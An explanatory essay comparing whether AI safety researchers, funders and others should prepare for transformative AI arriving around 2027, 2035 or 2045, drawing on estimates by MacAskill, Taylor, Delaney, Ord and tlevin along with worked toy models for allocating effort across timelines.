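MacAskill and Taylor each guessed how likely the world is to get past four obstacles if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each probability assumes that there is no takeover and that the world has got past the obstacles in the rows above. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the value of the future, because MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. They leave out any further obstacles, which they assume are equally hard at every date.

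| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources: avoided | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
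| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor explains the figures in her first row. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and China a 10% chance. If the United States dominates, she puts the risk of a coup there at 22%. If China does, she puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2035 she puts the American coup risk at only 10%, partly because the world is better prepared, but China's chance of dominance rises to 30%. By 2045 China's chance is 50%, and the total risk is higher again.

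On Taylor's figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027, to the expected value of the future if AI arrives in 2035. The same cut adds only 0.0021 if AI arrives in 2027, so it would have to be 29% larger, or 1.29 points, to do as much good. On MacAskill's figures it would have to be 54% larger, because 0.068 divided by 0.044 is 1.54. MacAskill expects a much worse future than Taylor does at every date, but the comparison depends only on the ratio between dates.

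Aiming at 2045 instead of 2035 requires a cut 58% larger on MacAskill's figures and 93% larger on Taylor's. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, so the 93% should be about 75%. The correction doesn't change how the dates rank.

The lead of 2035 over 2027 depends almost entirely on the last two obstacles. If 2027 had the same figures for them as 2035, the lead would shrink from 29% to about 4% in Taylor's estimates and from 54% to about 6% in MacAskill's. Taylor says her figures for both obstacles are guesses she can't justify in detail, and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about the last row.

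They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They initially expected the future to be better on longer timelines, but lost confidence in this partly because they had underestimated how much China's growing chance of dominance would matter. They think planners should remember to include the value of the future, but they put much less weight on the numbers.

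### The assumption about China

One reader complained that the note barely explained why the United States should be expected to lose its lead just because AI took longer, which is an important premise. The note does say that China may learn to make its own advanced chips and may be able to build factories faster, which would matter more in a later takeoff. These are good reasons to raise China's chances on a long timeline, but they don't show that its chance of dominance should rise to 50%.

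On Taylor's figures, if China's chance of dominance stayed at 10% at every date and the United States gained the difference, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in 2045 would rise from 75% to 90%. That alone would raise the value of the 2045 future only to 0.19. But the worry about China also lowers the estimates in the last two rows, because MacAskill and Taylor both think good values and open debate are less likely under Chinese dominance. If those rows were as favourable in 2045 as in 2035, the future would be worth about 0.30 at both dates, compared with 0.21 in 2027.

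So without the assumption about China, the long timeline could be as valuable as the medium one, and the case for 2027 would have to depend on a larger reduction in risk. MacAskill also mentions an opposing consideration, which he credits to Taylor. If AI produces ideas that spread easily and corrupt people's values, a state that controls information might protect its citizens better than an open society.

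### Different advice for different people

Although a 2035 future is more valuable, Forethought advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to aim their work against takeover at 2027 timelines. It thinks they can plausibly cut the risk by 30–50% more in those timelines. Other guesses about leverage are much larger. tlevin assumes that work does three times as much good if the crucial decisions come before 2029 as when they come between 2029 and 2036. In one online discussion, a participant guessed that leverage falls by a factor of 10 for each decade that AI is further off, and another guessed a factor of 3 to 5. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, a factor of 3 per decade comes to 2.4, and a factor of 10 comes to 6.3.

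The guess of 10 was based mainly on neglectedness, or how few people are working on a problem. The participant thought that if the AI safety community keeps growing at its recent pace, nearly 1,000 times as much work could go into a 20-year timeline as into a 5-year one, so one person's work would be a far smaller share of the total. The guess also allows for some of that work making the problem easier to solve.

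Likelihood can outweigh these differences. If someone considers 2035 three times as likely as 2027, the cut in risk in 2027 would have to be 3.9 times as large as in 2035 to compensate on Taylor's figures, or 4.6 times on MacAskill's. The time left until the end of 2027 has also shrunk, from almost two years when the note appeared in January 2026 to about one year by late 2026.

Funders get different advice, which is to aim at about 2035. On a short timeline, the shortage is of people who can do useful work, and funders would struggle to find projects that could absorb tens of billions of dollars before AI arrives. A slower takeoff could also give funders a long time to hire AI workers. Once one AI can do a job, a funder could pay for as many equally skilled copies as she liked, without having to find and train each one. But this helps only if the AI is trustworthy and its owners will sell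 enough of its time.

People improving the rest of the future are tentatively advised to aim at about 2045. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% on the short timeline and 80% on the long one, the same improvement is worth a third more there. These percentages are invented, since the note doesn't estimate takeover risk. But loss of influence could easily cancel a gain of that size. For example, people at today's leading companies may listen to concerns about whether AI systems can suffer, while officials running a government project might not.

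MacAskill's low estimates of the future's value also affect which kind of work to choose. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70%, raising the value of a future without takeover by 0.01 adds 0.007 to expected value, about ten times the 0.00068 added by cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035. On Taylor's figures, the difference is less than threefold. Someone who shares MacAskill's low expectations therefore has more reason to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and so to prepare for a later date. This comparison leaves out difficulty, however. An increase of 0.01 would make MacAskill's 2035 future 15% better, which might be much harder than cutting takeover risk by one point.

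A commenter on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the note, thought that the community prioritized medium and long timelines far too little, perhaps because of social pressures. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort goes to each timeline.

### Where the danger is and where success is possible

Delaney's rule of thumb is to focus on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is about the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast as of March 2026, and some time between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's.

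Delaney weighs two arguments that support opposite priorities, depending on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. A person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from an unusually early arrival, even if that is improbable, because the world would be least prepared. She should therefore concentrate on short timelines. But a person who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect almost nobody to survive an early arrival. Any good outcome would then probably come on a long timeline, so he should work to improve the chances there.

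The optimist and pessimist in the table are invented, and they hold the same beliefs about dates. The last two rows use the S-shaped curve from the earlier models, on which extra work changes the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. Those rows are based on the assumption that a person could add the same amount of useful work on every timeline.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
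| Probability of the timeline | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Optimist: risk of catastrophe | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Pessimist: risk of catastrophe | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Optimist: share of all catastrophes | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Pessimist: share of all successes | 8% | 31% | 62% |
| Optimist: share of the good that extra work does | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Pessimist: share of the good that extra work does | 10% | 36% | 54% |

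The optimist should focus mostly on the short timeline and the pessimist on the long one, although they agree about when AI will arrive. This may explain why some people who are very worried about AI choose projects that would take decades. But the result depends on the risk falling as timelines lengthen. A pessimist who thought the risk was 90% at every date would not have this reason to focus on the long timeline.

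Which timelines to prepare for also depends on a person's position. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and would have more influence if AI came later. Delaney therefore recommends that people now working at AI companies or in key government posts focus on very short timelines, while high-school students focus on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. The type of work matters too. A company's internal rules can make a difference within months, whereas the policies of China and of middle powers matter more on medium and long timelines. Work on American policy is useful on almost all timelines.

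### Should urgent work come first?

A reader turned Delaney's point about keeping time to change strategy into a rule that people should do work for short timelines now and leave work for long timelines until later, if that time comes.

This works well for tasks that people can do just as well shortly before AI arrives, but badly for tasks whose steps must be done in order over many years. If AI arrives at the end of 2046 and a treaty needs twenty years of negotiation, verification trials and trust-building, a team that starts in 2029 will not finish in time.

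The harm from a delay is easier to overlook when the arrival date is uncertain. A fifteen-year research project might be useful only if it finishes before AI arrives. It would finish at the end of 2041 if it started at the end of 2026, or at the end of 2043 if the researchers first spent two years on urgent work. The delay does harm only if AI arrives in 2042 or 2043. If the chance of that is 4%, and the chance of a later arrival is 36%, the delay lowers the project's chance of finishing in time from 40% to 36%. This reduces its expected value by a tenth, which might be reasonable in exchange for two years of urgent work.

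Repeated delays reduce the project's value much more. If the chance of arrival in each later year is also 2%, the project would lose half of its original value after five such delays. Each delay does more harm to work that grows. A field that expands by 20% a year will be 31% smaller at every later date if its founders start two years late.

### Dividing 500 people between two dates

A group that thinks short and long timelines are equally likely doesn't necessarily have to split its people equally between them. Suppose only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If half of them prepare for each date, the nearer date will have received 2,500 years of work by the time it comes. If AI doesn't arrive then, all 500 can spend the next ten years preparing for the later date. That adds 5,000 years of work to the 2,500 already done, so the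 later date gets three times as much work as the nearer one.

To give each case the same total, all 500 must work on the nearer case for the first ten years. Each case then gets 5,000 years of work. If the nearer date were 8 years away instead of 10, equal totals would be impossible, because the nearer case would get at most 4,000 years of work and the later one at least 6,000. A growing workforce makes the imbalance worse, because most of the growth comes after the nearer date has passed.

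Aiming for equal total work on the two cases makes sense only under certain assumptions. One, from Cotton-Barratt, is that each doubling of the work done on a problem adds about the same chance of success. If the two cases are also equally important, and work on the later case is no more useful when done early, the best plan is to put everyone on the nearer case.

Putting everyone on the nearer case stops being the best plan as soon as early work on the later case is worth more than late work. Suppose each early year of work is worth three later ones, because the people who start now will train others and find the right questions. Under the same assumption about doublings, the best plan puts about 333 people on the nearer case and 167 on the later one. If early work is worth less than late work, because most of it will be out of date, nobody should work on the later case yet.

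The example is about people's time, which they can't save for later. A charity can save the money it doesn't spend on short timelines and spend it on long ones, so it faces a weaker form of the same problem.

### Planning across a wide range of dates

Most people see more than two possible arrival dates for transformative AI. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that planners should take the whole range of credible dates into account. His example is Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon but whose forecast at the time gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By that forecast, a planner who assumed AI would arrive in the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

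Ord describes two ways governments misuse uncertainty. Some officials treat it as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also think it may not. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't until AI is about to arrive, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

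He proposes hedging instead, with people giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early arrival. One reader disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment rests on an unstated assumption that there will be decades to use the results.

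Taking later dates seriously would change how people behave as well as which projects they choose. Ord recommends being more open to ideas that are politically impossible today and spending less time on daily AI news. He also recommends being less willing to compromise one's values to please the people who now run the leading companies, since others may be in charge by 2035. He advises against making claims that would discredit the field if AI took longer than expected.

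He also shows that the chance of AI arriving early often reduces the value of a long project by less than people suppose. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within the five years a book needs at about one in five. A book that would be worthless after AI arrived therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. When he began *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he worried that AI might arrive before the book could do any good. He now thinks writing it was among the best things he has done, because many people working on these risks tell him it inspired them to start. His own success is weak evidence about the average book, though, because he can't hear from people whose long projects failed.

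The size of the reduction depends on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's forecast of March 2026, a book begun late that year would keep between 37% and 50% of its value. To beat a quick project, it would have to do at least twice as much good, compared with only 25% more on Ord's forecast. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival. This seems reasonable for someone who shares his forecast, but too generous for anyone who expects AI before 2030.

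Even when the range of possible dates is wide, a project also doesn't have to be useful across all of it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists as a common mistake choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact. Suppose an early and a late arrival are equally likely. One project does 10 units of good only if AI comes early, another does 12 only if it comes late, and a third does 5 either way. The third has the smallest worst-case regret, because it never falls more than 7 units short of the best choice. But it averages 5 units, while the late project averages 6. A community with many people can put some on the early project and some on the late one, so it has less need for the compromise project than a nervous individual might.

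Ord told Wiblin in that interview that his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. He wanted governments to hedge against an early arrival while also building institutions and treaties that might take many years.

### When the important decisions get made

Arrival dates can also mislead people about when their work will matter. Some important decisions about AI have probably been made already, and others will come well after AI research is automated. tlevin suggests asking when the most important decisions will be made, and adjusting for how much one's work could affect them. Greenblatt's weights, which tlevin reports from a conversation, are in the second column below. tlevin triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, which gives the last column.

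| Period | Share of decision importance | Assumed leverage | Share after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

tlevin applies the weights to someone considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If she assumes that only the years before a median arrival date at the end of 2033 count, the choice is a tie. Starting work at once gives her seven years, and the degree gives her five years that are each worth 1.4.

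With Greenblatt's weights, the degree is slightly better. If she starts work at once, she is present for 60% of the important decisions. If she studies first, she is present for 45%, but her extra effectiveness makes that worth 63%. Adjusting for leverage makes the years she would miss count three times as much, so starting at once is worth 90 on the same scale, while the degree is still worth 63. The degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth taking.

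The answer is very sensitive to the assumed leverage. The two choices tie if work before 2029 is only 1.2 times as effective as work in the following eight years. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and tlevin says the number could be completely wrong. But most of the leverage guesses in this debate are well above 1.2, so the case for starting work at once doesn't depend on the factor being as high as 3.
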